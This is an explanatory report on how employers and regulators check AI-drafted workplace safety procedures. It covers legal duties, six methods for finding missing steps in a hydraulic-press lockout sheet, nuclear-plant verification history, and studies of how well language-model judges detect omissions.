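British law is less specific. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to provide safe systems of work so far as is reasonably practicable, which leaves them to decide how. HSE says the law therefore applies regardless of the technology, and that employers must assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety. Using AI to draft a lockout sheet would seem to qualify, since an error in one can kill someone, although HSE doesn't mention AI-written procedures in its statement. According to the minutes of an HSE board meeting (2026), inspectors are alert to the use of AI, but employers remain responsible for identifying and managing its risks.

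Employers in New Brunswick have a broad duty as well as specific ones. Those with 20 or more regular employees in the province need a written safety programme that provides for preparing any work procedures the law requires, according to WorkSafeNB's *Emergency Procedures and Planning*. WorkSafeNB advises that employers using AI must still exercise due diligence and should check every draft before using it.

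| Rules | Who answers | What check they require |
|---|---|---|
| US drug manufacturing | Manufacturer | The quality unit approves or rejects each procedure |
| US process safety | Employer | The employer certifies procedures every year |
| US lockout | Employer | Another authorised employee inspects each procedure every year |
| British health and safety law | Employer | Whatever is reasonably practicable |

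An employer can also be punished for having no procedure at all. OHS Insider's *New Brunswick MIR* describes a case in which two powerline technicians fell almost 16 metres when a transmission pole failed, and one later died. In April 2026 their employer, New Brunswick Power, received a $75,000 fine after pleading guilty to failing to prepare a written procedure for taking injured workers to the nearest health-care facility, though such a procedure could not have prevented the fall.

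That case didn't involve AI, but it suggests an awkward incentive. An inspector can establish in minutes that a document doesn't exist, but needs to know the job to find a gap in an existing one. An employer can use a language model to produce the missing document almost instantly, and a manager who mainly fears a fine may not go on to check it for gaps.

### How good does the review have to be?

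The rules specify who must check a procedure and sometimes how often, but contain very little detail about how to check it. None of them sets a minimum time for reading a draft, requires the reviewer to visit the machine, or explains how to search for a missing step. FDA's letter to Purolea requires documents to be accurate and comply with the regulations, but leaves the company to decide how to achieve this.

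The Texas City refinery issued yearly certificates for an outdated start-up procedure. The process safety rule required the certificates to be true, but the refinery could produce them without anybody watching a start-up, so such certificates can be weak evidence that a procedure is current.

The yearly lockout inspection has a similar weakness. Suppose an inspector watches a fitter follow all five steps on the faulty press sheet. Comparing the job only with the sheet would reveal no problem, but comparing it with OSHA's rule would show that the release of stored energy is missing. OSHA's wording supports the second comparison, because it requires the inspector to ensure that workers are following both the procedure and the standard. But the certificate has to list only the machine, the date, the employees involved and the inspector's name, so it would look the same whichever comparison the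 inspector made.

There are good reasons to leave the method open. Some documents need far less review than others, and the people at a plant usually know its dangers better than a legislator does. British law from 1974 can apply to language models because it doesn't specify how employers must write or check their documents. Reviewers might also tick the boxes on a compulsory form for AI drafts without reading it.

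A weak review often comes to light only after an accident. In Britain, an employer facing prosecution has to prove that it did what was reasonably practicable. In Canada, an employer relying on the defence of due diligence has to show that it took all reasonable care. A court can then ask how long the reviewer spent on the sheet and whether anybody looked at the press. The court therefore does judge the quality of the review, but too late to protect the fitter. An employer that expects those questions may review more carefully beforehand, but a small workshop may never have heard of them.

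Waldstein proposes a standard that inspectors could apply sooner. According to NutraIngredients, he says staff should be able to defend the "what and why" of their quality documents instead of passing responsibility to AI. This standard would expose people who sign text they don't understand, as seems to have happened at Purolea. It would help less with the press sheet, because an engineer could explain all five of its steps. The inspector would also have to ask what dangers the press presents and where the sheet addresses each one.

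Post's proposal for a named person has a clear practical benefit, as somebody who finds a fault then knows whom to tell. But a name on the sheet doesn't give that person enough knowledge or time, and it may mostly give the company somebody to blame. Tradesafe tested attitudes to blame in an experiment within its survey. It showed workers a safety procedure containing a mistake and varied, at random, how the company had produced it. These are the shares who blamed company leaders or the safety department for a resulting serious injury, as Human Resources Director reports them:

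| Origin of the procedure | Blamed leaders or safety department |
|---|---|
| AI draft without review | 56% |
| Written by a person | 49% |
| AI draft with review | 39% |

If the three groups were about the same size, chance could easily explain the difference between the first two rows, but probably not the 17-point difference between the reviewed and unreviewed drafts. Human Resources Director doesn't say whom the other workers blamed when somebody had reviewed the draft, but some of the blame presumably moved to the reviewer. The experiment measured opinions about an imaginary accident and has no bearing on legal liability, but it suggests that a reviewer's signature can draw attention away from the managers who decided how many drafts one person had to check. A company that names a reviewer should also let that person refuse a draft or ask for more time.

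Regulators may say more about what a proper review involves. HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI, but it hasn't said whether the guidance will cover procedures that models write. HSE is also researching how people in major hazard industries perform when they leave some of their thinking to a machine.

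## Which tests would find a missing safety-critical step?

Reading a draft is a weak way to find what it lacks. A plant needs tests that compare the draft with something else, such as the machine, the law or a fitter doing the job. Six tests do this, and each misses some faults that another would find. Adding a second fault to the press sheet will show how the tests differ.

Suppose compressed air works the clamps on the press, and the isolation step also tells the fitter to close air valve V-12. The correct valve is tagged V-21. V-12 supplies the machine next door, so a fitter who follows the sheet leaves the clamps connected to the air supply. The sheet now has a wrong valve label as well as the missing pressure release.

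### The nuclear model

Nuclear plants have the most developed system for testing procedures. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC told reactor owners to reanalyse possible accidents and improve the emergency procedures that control-room crews follow. Its August 1982 guidelines for writing these procedures, NUREG-0899, call for both verification and validation.

In a report on the Crystal River plant in Florida, the NRC (1988) explains that owners of similar reactors jointly wrote a generic guideline, which each plant adapted. Each plant had to submit its own technical guidelines with reasons for any differences from the generic one, a writer's guide, a plan for verification and validation, and a training programme. NRC teams then tried out the finished procedures at Crystal River and, a few weeks later, at San Onofre in California, where they also used a simulator (NRC, 1988).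 Their reports are useful because they record what outsiders found after the plants had done their own checks.

### Tracing hazards to steps

The last section suggested that reviewers list the steps they expect before they open the draft. Hazard tracing turns that list into a record:

1. Go to the machine with its diagrams and list every hazard and every source of energy, without looking at the draft.
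2. Beside each one, write how a worker removes or controls it and how the worker can tell that this has worked.
3. Open the draft and enter the number of the step that does it.
4. Treat every blank as a missing step until somebody shows otherwise.

The list should include dangers that arise only when something fails. The Department of Energy's *CRAD, Verification and Validation of Facilities Procedures Assessment Plan* (2003) expects operating procedures to cover abnormal and emergency conditions as well as normal ones. For the press, the result might look like this:

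| Energy source | How to control it | Step on the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity to the pump motor | Open the disconnect switch and lock it | 3 and 4 |
| Compressed air to the clamps | Close the air valve | 3 |
| Oil under pressure in the accumulator | Bleed it and read the gauge | none |
| Weight of the raised ram | Block the ram | none |

The blanks beside the oil and the ram reveal the missing step, which would have told the fitter to release the oil pressure and block the ram. The air row looks complete, so tracing doesn't reveal the wrong valve label unless somebody also reads the tag on the valve.

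Tracing can find missing steps only for items on the list. If a second accumulator sits behind a guard and nobody looks there, it won't have a row, so there will be no blank to show that its step is missing.

A filled cell can also mislead. At San Onofre, the NRC asked why one instruction left out three sub-steps that were in the generic guideline. The plant replied that the instruction used the verb "ensure", which its writer's guide defined as checking a condition and then taking whatever steps are necessary to bring it about. But at Crystal River, almost everybody the inspectors interviewed wrongly believed that "ensure" and "verify" meant the same thing. The step "ensure the system is safe" on a press sheet could fill every row of the table without leading anybody to bleed the accumulator. A step should therefore count as a control only if it names the action, such as bleeding the accumulator.

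### Asking what happens if a step goes wrong

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team searches for problems by combining fixed guide words with each part of a process. The method began in chemical engineering. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), Kletz introduced the name in 1983, and use grew rapidly after OSHA issued its process safety standard in 1992. Lecture slides by Rausand (2005) include a version for procedures.

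In that version, the team asks of each step what would happen if a worker skipped it, did it late, did it in the wrong order or did only part of it. Teaching material from the University of Idaho also lists extra actions as a deviation. For each deviation, the team identifies causes and consequences, decides whether existing protections are good enough, and proposes a change if they aren't.

| Step on the press sheet | Deviation | What follows |
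|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Skipped | The motor can start, but pressing the start button at the last step should reveal this |
| Apply locks | Late | A colleague may close the switch again before the lock is on |
| Verify isolation | Done before isolating | Pressing the start button moves the ram |
| Verify isolation | Incomplete | The button tests only the electricity, so the oil may still be under pressure |

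HAZOP is less dependable than tracing for finding a missing step. The team can't ask what happens if the fitter skips the release step, because the draft doesn't contain one. They have to find the gap by asking about a neighbouring step, as in the last row, and this takes somebody who knows that the press stores pressure. HAZOP is much better at finding steps in the wrong order, because tracing ignores order.

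Crystal River's procedures had several steps in the wrong order. One emergency procedure sent operators to another procedure before they reached the sub-step that starts high-pressure injection of water into the reactor. Another, for shutting down from outside the control room, had operators use a remote panel to close off a flow at step 3.6, although control of the valves didn't pass to that panel until step 3.12. The inspectors found these faults without a HAZOP, but a HAZOP's questions about timing and order would also reveal them.

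For the wrong label, the team might ask what happens if the fitter closes some other valve, and would then probably add a check that the clamps have lost their air. That check protects the fitter even though the team hasn't noticed the wrong label.

The method is slow. Applying five guide words to the five steps of the press sheet produces 25 questions. At three minutes each, a team of four needs five person-hours to answer them, and a forty-step shutdown procedure would take the same team 40 person-hours. According to Process Improvement Institute's *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (2026), the 2008 edition of the main industry guidelines on hazard evaluation explains why, when and how to analyse procedures step by step. The consultancy estimates that about 20% of the largest chemical, petrochemical and refining companies have adopted this practice, even though their industry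 invented HAZOP.

### Comparing the text with the rule and the equipment data

The checker has to compare the sheet with the reference documents in both directions. The checker first goes through the rule and the manufacturer's manual and marks the step in the sheet that meets each requirement. Then the checker goes through the sheet and looks up every label, setting and unit in the current drawings and valve list.

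The easiest way to find the missing release step is to compare the press sheet's five steps with the six elements of OSHA's rule, which takes minutes. Checking the valve list should also reveal the wrong label, if the list is up to date.

A comparison like this could have found a serious gap in the emergency procedures at the Rancho Seco nuclear plant in California. On 26 December 1985 the plant lost power to its integrated control system, and the reactor cooled too quickly. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-64, Supplement 1* (1987) points out that the owners' generic guideline contained an explicit procedure for such a failure, but the plant's own procedures did not.

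Comparing a procedure with its guideline produces many suspected omissions, and somebody who knows the plant has to sort them. At San Onofre, the inspectors raised nine questions about the first instruction alone, three of them about why something in the guideline was missing. The plant said that the verb "ensure" covered the missing sub-steps. For the missing directions on emergency boration, which means adding boron to the coolant to shut down the nuclear reaction, it replied that operators practise the steps until they can do them from memory. In the third case, it agreed to add an action to the next revision.

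The reply about boration is reasonable for licensed operators who train on a simulator. A plant could give the same reply about its fitters and the accumulator only if it trains them and checks that they remember the training.

Checking a procedure against a general rule can miss a step that is specific to one machine. OSHA's rule requires the release of stored energy but doesn't specify where a particular press stores it. The checker also has to start with the right rule, since some of the AI-written documents that worried New Brunswick's regulator cited other provinces' laws.

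### Talking it through at a table

A table-top exercise needs a fitter, an engineer, somebody new to the press, and a facilitator. The facilitator describes a job, such as replacing the seal, and asks each person what they would do next and what they would expect to see. The group reads the next step only after everyone has answered. One person writes down every action mentioned that is missing from the sheet.

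*Getting everyone to the table*, which describes table-top exercises with hospital staff, found that participants' answers revealed much about their work and the documents that govern it. It recommends showing participants realistic images instead of summarising the data for them. For the press, the facilitator could show a photograph of a pressure gauge that still reads 150 bar after the lock is on, and ask what the fitter should do. Someone has to think of using that photograph, which is easier after hazard tracing.

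Without it, the group finds the missing release only if someone at the table has bled a press before and thinks to mention it. The group will probably also miss the wrong label, because when someone says "the air valve", everybody knows which one they mean. At Crystal River, operators said the procedures' names for equipment matched the names they used themselves, even where the control panel labels were different.

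What people say at a table can also differ from what they do. The same operators thought they could keep their place well enough with several procedures open, but when the inspectors watched them, they were using their fingers and loose sheets of paper to do it.

### Walking it through at the machine

In a walk-through, a fitter stands at the press and reads the steps aloud one at a time. For each step, the fitter points to the named part, reads its tag aloud and shows what to do. An observer records wrong names, hesitations, anything out of reach and any action the fitter adds.

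Nobody should loosen anything on the first pass, because the written procedure may lack the step that makes doing so safe. The fitter can instead mime the work up to the seal.

The fitter will discover the wrong label as soon as they look for V-12. The test reveals the missing release step if the fitter reaches for the bleed valve and the observer notices that the sheet does not include that step. If the step the fitter added is safe, it should be written into the sheet, as HSE also advises.

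Someone other than the author should test a procedure. The Crystal River plant had done table-top reviews, control-room walk-throughs and simulator exercises, but the person who wrote most of the procedures had also done most of the walk-throughs. Inspectors still found many mismatches between the procedures and the labels. They blamed the author's familiarity with the text and asked the plant to repeat the reviews and walk-throughs with different people.

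The inspectors added that these people needn't be licensed operators, who might overlook such problems because of their expertise. An expert goes to the right valve whatever the sheet calls it. A newcomer has to look for the name on the tag, but won't notice that a release step is missing if they have never heard of it. The press sheet therefore needs two walk-throughs, one by an experienced press fitter and one by someone who relies only on the sheet.

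Some faults are almost impossible to find except in the place where the procedure will be used. At San Onofre, one instruction called for fire hoses, but there were no fittings for them near the diesel fire pump. Another required operators to use valves that were hard to reach. Even a careful reader could have missed both problems in the text.

### Rehearsing the job

In a rehearsal, people carry out the procedure under realistic conditions on a simulator, a test rig or the machine itself. OEI, which prepared the validation programme for unit 1 of the Nine Mile Point nuclear plant, planned simulator exercises with scenario outlines, checklists, questionnaires for the operators and a form for resolving each discrepancy.

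Rehearsal shows how steps work together. During one exercise at San Onofre, the crew could not meet a safety criterion in the procedure for recovering from a reactor shutdown, so they returned to the general recovery procedure. The plant already met that procedure's less strict criterion, so following it would have led them straight back to the shutdown procedure, although each procedure looked sensible by itself.

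It can also show whether people can tell when to act. During a loss of cooling water at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, operators could not clearly tell from their instruments when they were supposed to start an emergency cooling method. According to the NRC, the plant's programme for improving its procedures had not uncovered this problem. The operators also wanted to wait in case the normal water supply came back, so better instruments might not have been enough. An instruction sheet for a press that says "continue when pressure is safe" would have a similar fault if the gauge did not show which pressures are safe.

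Whether a rehearsal finds the missing step depends on the scenario. If pressure stays trapped on 1 job in 100, as in the earlier example, ten rehearsals on ordinary days have about a 10% chance of encountering it. Staff therefore have to charge the accumulator on purpose, which they will do only if someone already knows that the press can hold pressure. During the rehearsal, the supervisor stops the fitter before the first connection and reads the gauge.

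The inspectors at Crystal River found one of the more worrying faults by imagining a severe enough accident, and no ordinary trial would have revealed it. After massive damage to the reactor core, pipes full of contaminated water might make part of a building too radioactive to enter, and operators had to close a breaker there. The remedy was to close the breaker earlier.

A rehearsal can also take place while a system is still being designed. *A Rapid Procedure Development Approach for Multi-stage Validation* (Jurski, Ulrich and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Idaho National Laboratory in which procedures were developed alongside the design of a system that diverts heat from a nuclear plant to industrial uses such as making hydrogen. Operators ran scenarios on two full-scope simulators, and between rounds the researchers refined the procedures, the screens and the way of operating. The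 main result is that this approach is feasible, which is encouraging for new machines because no experienced worker exists to supply a missing step. A plant that is installing a press could try the procedure while the supplier's engineers are still on site.

### The press sheet through all six tests

| Test | Missing pressure release | Wrong valve label |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard tracing | Yes, if the list includes the accumulator: no step controls the oil | No: the air row looks complete |
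| Procedural HAZOP | Probably: the team asks what the start button fails to test | Unlikely, though it may add a check that protects the fitter |
| Comparison with rule and data | Yes: OSHA requires the release | Yes, if the valve list is current |
| Table-top | Only if somebody present knows the step | Unlikely: people say "the air valve" |
| Walk-through | Likely with an experienced fitter, unlikely with a novice | Yes, if the fitter reads the tag |
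| Rehearsal | Yes, if the accumulator is charged and somebody reads the gauge | Likely: the clamps still have air |

Comparing the procedure with the rule and doing a walk-through would find both faults with a few hours' work. Hazard tracing at the machine is also worth doing because it can find hazards that aren't listed in any rule, such as the accumulator behind the guard. The people who run the later tests can use its results to decide what to try.

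### How many faults, and at what cost?

Good counts for each stage are hard to find. At Crystal River, the inspectors made 57 technical comments on 14 of the 22 procedures they reviewed. At least 13 concerned something missing, such as a caution, an exit condition or the direction in which to turn a dial. In two comments, the inspectors asked for a whole new step, one of them covering what to do if pressure in the reactor building rises after operators stop the water spray. The comments from all the inspectors' methods are counted together, so the counts don't show which method found the most.

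The dates and team lists give a rough idea of the effort. Six inspectors spent ten working days at Crystal River, or just under three person-days per procedure. At San Onofre, seven inspectors spent ten working days on 15 instructions, or nearly five person-days each. These figures exclude preparation and plant staff's time. These were long emergency procedures that refer to one another, so checking a press sheet should take far less time.

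*Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* reports 74 rehearsals, unannounced or planned, held on hospital wards over two years. They revealed 106 distinct hidden threats, or 1.43 per rehearsal. Equipment accounted for 21 of these, including a kit that contained the wrong size of needle. Another 41 concerned resources and the wider system, such as confusion over who was leading. Much of what a rehearsal finds therefore has little to do with the wording of a document.

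Nuclear plants, too, have often tested their procedures poorly despite good rules on testing. By 1987, the NRC had evaluated ten plant owners and found that eight had not adequately verified and validated their emergency procedures. The NRC's *Information Notice 92-76* (1992) reports that inspections up to September 1991 still found weaknesses at many plants, including incomplete steps and equipment that operators couldn't reach. The NRC (1994) also criticised a lack of rigour at another plant. All these plants had a regulator, a generic guideline and trained staff, whereas a workshop with one press has none of these.

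Guides for writers don't remove the need for tests. The Energy Department's 1992 standard for procedure writers had been archived by 2019, according to EFCOG's *HPI Crosswalk with DOE documents* (2019). One of the department's laboratories has since produced its own guide, *Technical Procedures Writer's Guide* by Greenwald-Yarnell, Gilmore and Schutte, which aims to reduce confusion and ambiguity for the person following the steps. That is worth doing, but language models already write clear steps, and clear wording doesn't help when a step is missing.

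### Measuring review with planted omissions

A plant can remove steps from a procedure on purpose to measure how well its own reviewers find the gaps, much as Biro and colleagues inserted errors into messages to patients.

The plant takes procedures that it has tested thoroughly, deletes one safety-critical step from each copy, and renumbers the remaining steps to hide the gap. The deleted steps should resemble ones that were missing from real drafts. Reviewers know that some of the procedures they see are tests, but not which ones. They should also get some complete procedures, because otherwise a reviewer who calls everything incomplete would score perfectly. Afterwards, somebody collects and destroys every altered copy so that nobody follows one by mistake.

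Suppose reviewers see 20 altered sheets and find 7 of the missing steps. Their detection rate is 35%, but with only 20 sheets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 57%. If they found 35 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 26% and 45%.

Even from this small trial, the 60% assumed in the original estimate of unsafe jobs looks too high for this plant. At a rate of 35%, with the other assumptions unchanged, the expected number of unsafe jobs rises from 4 to 6.5. Across the interval, it ranges from about 4 to 8.

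The rate also helps to estimate how many genuine omissions remain. If the same reviewers find four in a batch of new drafts, and they find 35% of those that exist, the total is about 4 / 0.35 = 11, so about seven remain. Using the ends of the rate's interval, between 3 and 18 remain. The true uncertainty is wider because chance also affects how many genuine omissions the reviewers find.

A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence than it looks. Reviewers who find only three in four gaps would still find all ten in a ten-gap test about 6% of the time (0.75^10). Comparing two methods requires an even longer test. If ordinary reading finds 7 of 20 gaps and hazard tracing finds 13 of another 20, hazard tracing's real advantage could be anything from zero to about 55 percentage points.

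Twenty verdicts on the same few omissions are also less informative than verdicts on twenty different ones, because everyone may miss the same obscure one. The result applies only to the kinds of omission the plant chose to test. These can't include missing steps that would guard against hazards nobody at the plant has thought of, so the measured detection rate is probably too high for the most dangerous omissions.

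### Matching the effort to the harm

Few plants could run all six tests on every sheet. A sensible way to divide the effort is to ask what the worst result would be if any one step were missing, and to answer by looking at the equipment. These hours are assumptions for a plant with 100 short procedures:

| Worst result of a missing step | Procedures | Tests | Person-hours each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
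| Death or permanent injury | 10 | All six | 20 | 200 |
| Lesser injury or serious damage | 30 | Tracing, comparison, walk-through | 5 | 150 |
| Wasted time | 60 | Quick comparison | 0.5 | 30 |

The total is 380 hours, compared with 2,000 for testing everything fully. The press sheet belongs in the top row even if the draft describes a simple seal change.

The extra work on the top row is easy to justify. Suppose that 5% of drafts for dangerous jobs lack a critical step and that ordinary review finds 35% of these gaps, leaving 3.25% of sheets faulty. If hazard tracing then finds four-fifths of the remaining gaps, it removes the fault from 2.6% of sheets. Assuming, as before, that each faulty sheet leads to 200 unsafe jobs, tracing takes about two hours per sheet and prevents an average of 5.2 unsafe jobs.

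The amount of testing should depend on more than severity. A sheet for a new machine should get more testing than one for a familiar machine, since fitters are less likely to compensate for a missing step. A sheet for a job that beginners often do should also get more testing.

### When to test again

A procedure that passed every test can become wrong when the equipment it describes changes. At San Onofre, the plant and the control room had changed, but the emergency instructions had not been updated to match. Any alteration to the press, such as a new valve or a larger accumulator, should therefore trigger another test of the sheet before the press returns to use.

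Edits need testing too. OEI's verification programme for Nine Mile Point covered new emergency procedures and revisions that significantly affected their technical or editorial content. Under that rule, someone could delete the line that releases the pressure and skip verification because a one-line edit seems insignificant. A better rule would be to test any edit that changes or removes a step that controls a hazard. The tracing table shows which steps those are.

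When a language model revises a sheet, it may also lose or garble lines that nobody asked it to change. Unless somebody compares the two versions line by line, the plant should treat the revised sheet as a new draft. The same applies to a translation or a shortened card.

Other good reasons to retest come from outside the document, such as an accident or near miss, a change in the law, an omission found in the sheet for a similar machine, or the retirement of the fitters who always bled the accumulator. A new way to test can also be a reason. Crystal River, for example, agreed to validate its emergency procedures again once it had a simulator of its own plant.

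Scheduled reviews are a useful backstop, but only if they involve more than reading the procedure. Crystal River reviewed its procedures every two years, but inspectors noted that these reviews didn't require a walk-through or a simulator. In the yearly lockout inspection that OSHA requires, someone already watches the job, so a plant could add the tracing table with little extra work.

If the plant has kept the table, a retest can cover only what has changed. A new air valve affects one row, and checking that row and walking through the isolation step may take half an hour.

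These tests protect people only if the plant corrects the problems they find. *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* followed up 278 threats that rehearsals had revealed in 15 New Zealand hospitals. After three months, the hospitals had resolved 28%. They dealt with problems in equipment, layout and tasks more often than problems in teamwork or organisation, which gives some hope that a plant would correct a missing step in a written procedure.

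At San Onofre, some known faults in the instructions had lasted nine months because the writer's guide gave staff no way to make minor corrections, so they could change an emergency instruction only through a full formal revision. That rule protects procedures from careless edits, but it also keeps known faults in use. A plant can avoid both problems by withdrawing a sheet as soon as somebody finds a safety-critical gap and keeping the press locked out of production until a corrected sheet has passed its tests.

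## Can software or a second model do the checking?

Testing a sheet at the machine takes skilled people hours, whereas a second language model can read it in seconds. Chang and colleagues put the cost of judging 7,000 procedures with GPT-5 at about $15, or a fifth of a cent each. At that price, a model judge is worth having even if it catches only some of the gaps, unless people skip the other tests because it approved the procedure. Ordinary software can also check a procedure against fixed rules. It finds the missing release step more dependably than a model judge does, but only if someone has given it the information about the oil.

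### A judge with the answer in front of it

Chang and colleagues tested five model judges on the 200 everyday procedures that their three trained readers had labelled. The judges agreed with the readers' majority verdict 76.5% to 83.0% of the time. GPT-5 did best, agreeing on 83.7% of the procedures that the majority called faulty and 82.4% of those it called sound. A single human reader agreed with the others 85–88% of the time, so GPT-5 was nearly as good as a trained person at this task.

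Suppose a company puts 1,000 drafts through a judge with these rates, and 50 of the drafts are faulty:

| | Judge raises an alarm | Judge passes the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 50 faulty drafts | 42 | 8 |
| 950 sound drafts | 167 | 783 |

Only one alarm in five is real. If each takes ten minutes to look into, the 209 alarms take about 35 hours. The check reduces the share of faulty drafts from 5% of all drafts to about 1% of those that pass. But the sample was small. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 faulty and 108 sound procedures, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of roughly 75% to 90%. The judge might therefore miss from 5 to 13 of the 50 faults.

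A more serious limitation is that the judge compared each draft with a reference procedure from the web. Someone writing the first sheet for a new press has no such reference, and a plant that already had a correct sheet could issue that sheet instead of drafting a new one.

The 83.7% also covers every kind of critical failure, including wrong values and contradictions, so it doesn't show how many omissions GPT-5 caught. Judges were scored against the readers' majority verdict, so a judge that overlooked the same gap as the readers was marked right.

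### Do models notice missing text?

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences, and changes to computer code. The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that a model named with the share of its named lines that were actually missing. A perfect score is 100.

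The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 95.4 on numbers, 87.3 on poems and only 30.9 on code, for an average of 71.2. Finding added lines was much easier. On a matching test with insertions, three models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to refer back to earlier text. A deleted line leaves nothing to refer back to. In support, they found that marking each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. This would not help with the press sheet, because whoever placed the marker would already know that the step was missing.

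Later models do better on simple text. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports a rerun in which Claude 4 Sonnet scored nearly 99 on poems and 100 on numbers. On code, it scored only 23 or 45, depending on how the researchers built the prompt.

Poor scans can also make models worse at checking. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted stray spaces inside words, as poor scanning does, and asked models to find lines deleted from contracts, code and sums. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku all did worst with a moderate number of spaces and recovered somewhat when a space separated every letter. A plant should clean up the text of an old scanned manual before asking a model to compare a draft with it.

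Ordinary file-comparison software does the AbsenceBench task perfectly. When somebody revises an approved sheet, the plant should use that software to find deleted lines, and use the language model only to compare documents that express the same steps in different words.

In *StepBench*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on procedures, using 6,885 from the how-to site wikiHow. In one task, they removed a step, marked the gap and offered four candidates to fill it. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right one 73.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In another task, they replaced a step with one from a different procedure on a similar topic, and GPT-5.6 Sol located the replaced step 66.5% of the time. Yet when the same model wrote whole procedures, a model judge found no critical failure in 92.1% of them.

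These results are only weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol writes better than it checks, because the selection task accepts only one answer even where another might work, and human readers judged only 81.5% of a sample of the reference procedures correct. However, a checker of the press sheet would have no marked gap to look at and no four candidates to choose from, and the model made many mistakes even with both.

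Fox and colleagues removed those aids. They damaged a doctor's note by deleting one fact or by adding or altering text. They then gave a model judge the transcript of the consultation and the note, and compared its score for the damaged note with its score for the intact one. A judge that always scored the damaged note lower would get 1, and one that guessed would get 0.5. Eight designs of judge got 0.79 to 0.94 when text had been added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact had been deleted.

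Asking the judge to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes, including complete ones. One such design flagged 40% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones. Asking eight times and combining the answers helped only slightly. These judges ran with reasoning switched off and a short limit on their answers, as a firm might do to save money, so the results probably understate what a current model can do when allowed to reason at length.

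The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and found that model reviewers detected wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

### Asking about one fact at a time

The partial remedy that Fox and colleagues found was to list the facts first and then check the note for each one, with questions such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" They tried it in two ways:

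| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Both in a single prompt, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

According to *One note in three*, the single prompt caught 58.9% of the omissions graded critical. That is a clear improvement over judges that did barely better than chance, but the prompt still missed about four in ten.

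Both methods failed when the deleted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. A press sheet could easily have the same problem if its introduction warns that the accumulator stores oil under pressure but none of its steps releases that pressure. A judge that looks for any mention of stored pressure would pass the sheet, so the judge has to be asked which step empties the accumulator.

Adding a weak model judge can reduce the number of missing steps found if human reviewers become less careful. Suppose the reviewers find 35% of missing steps and the judge finds 24.6%, independently of them. Together they find 1 − 0.65 × 0.754, or 51%. But if the reviewers skim every sheet that the judge has passed and find only 10% of the remaining missing steps, the total is 1 − 0.90 × 0.754, or 32%, which is less than the reviewers found alone. A plant can avoid this by having reviewers record their comments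 before they see the judge's verdict.

### Why agreement between models proves little

A company might have one developer's model write the procedure and another developer's model check it. This helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same ones, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

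| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company were more alike. More accurate models were also more alike, even across different companies and designs. A plant that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get less variety than expected.

Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, to mark the other models' answers against its own. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. In the same way, a checker that doesn't associate hydraulic presses with stored pressure will approve a sheet that doesn't mention the pressure.

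The value of an approval depends on how many of the writer's omissions the checker can catch. Suppose 5% of drafts lack a critical step and the checker approves 90% of sound drafts:

| Share of the writer's omissions that the checker catches | Chance that an approved draft lacks the step |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 4.5% |

In the last row, the approval barely changes the chance, which was 5% before anybody checked. The figures from Kim and colleagues can't show which row applies, because they describe which wrong answer models choose, not how often a second model misses a step that the first one left out. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier.

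Adding more judges runs into the same difficulty. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper on panels of model judges with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. A standard formula shows how that can happen. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, this comes to 2.

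Giving the checker different evidence is likely to help more than using a model from a different company. A checker given the hydraulic diagram and the parts list can find an accumulator that was missing from the writing model's input, even if the checker and writer are copies of the same model.

### Can a model supply the hazard list?

Hazard tracing depends on a good list of hazards, and a model could write that list too. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested something similar. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and a version of Gemini, the same diagram of pipes and instruments and had each write a complete set of HAZOP tables.

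The tables closely resembled a set that an expert had prepared, with F1 similarity scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of the accident scenarios in them made sense. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At those rates, between 6 and 13 of them would be valid, and somebody would have to sort them from the rest.

Invalid scenarios mostly waste time. Missing ones are more dangerous, and the validity rate doesn't measure them. A list of ten valid hazards would score 100% even if it left out the accumulator.

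Lee and colleagues also found that the protections the models suggested were heavily weighted towards procedures rather than physical measures such as a relief valve. This makes it circular to check a procedure against the table, because each document relies on the other to cover the hazard. For example, the table might list trapped oil as a hazard and "follow the lockout procedure" as the protection, while the lockout procedure has no step for trapped oil.

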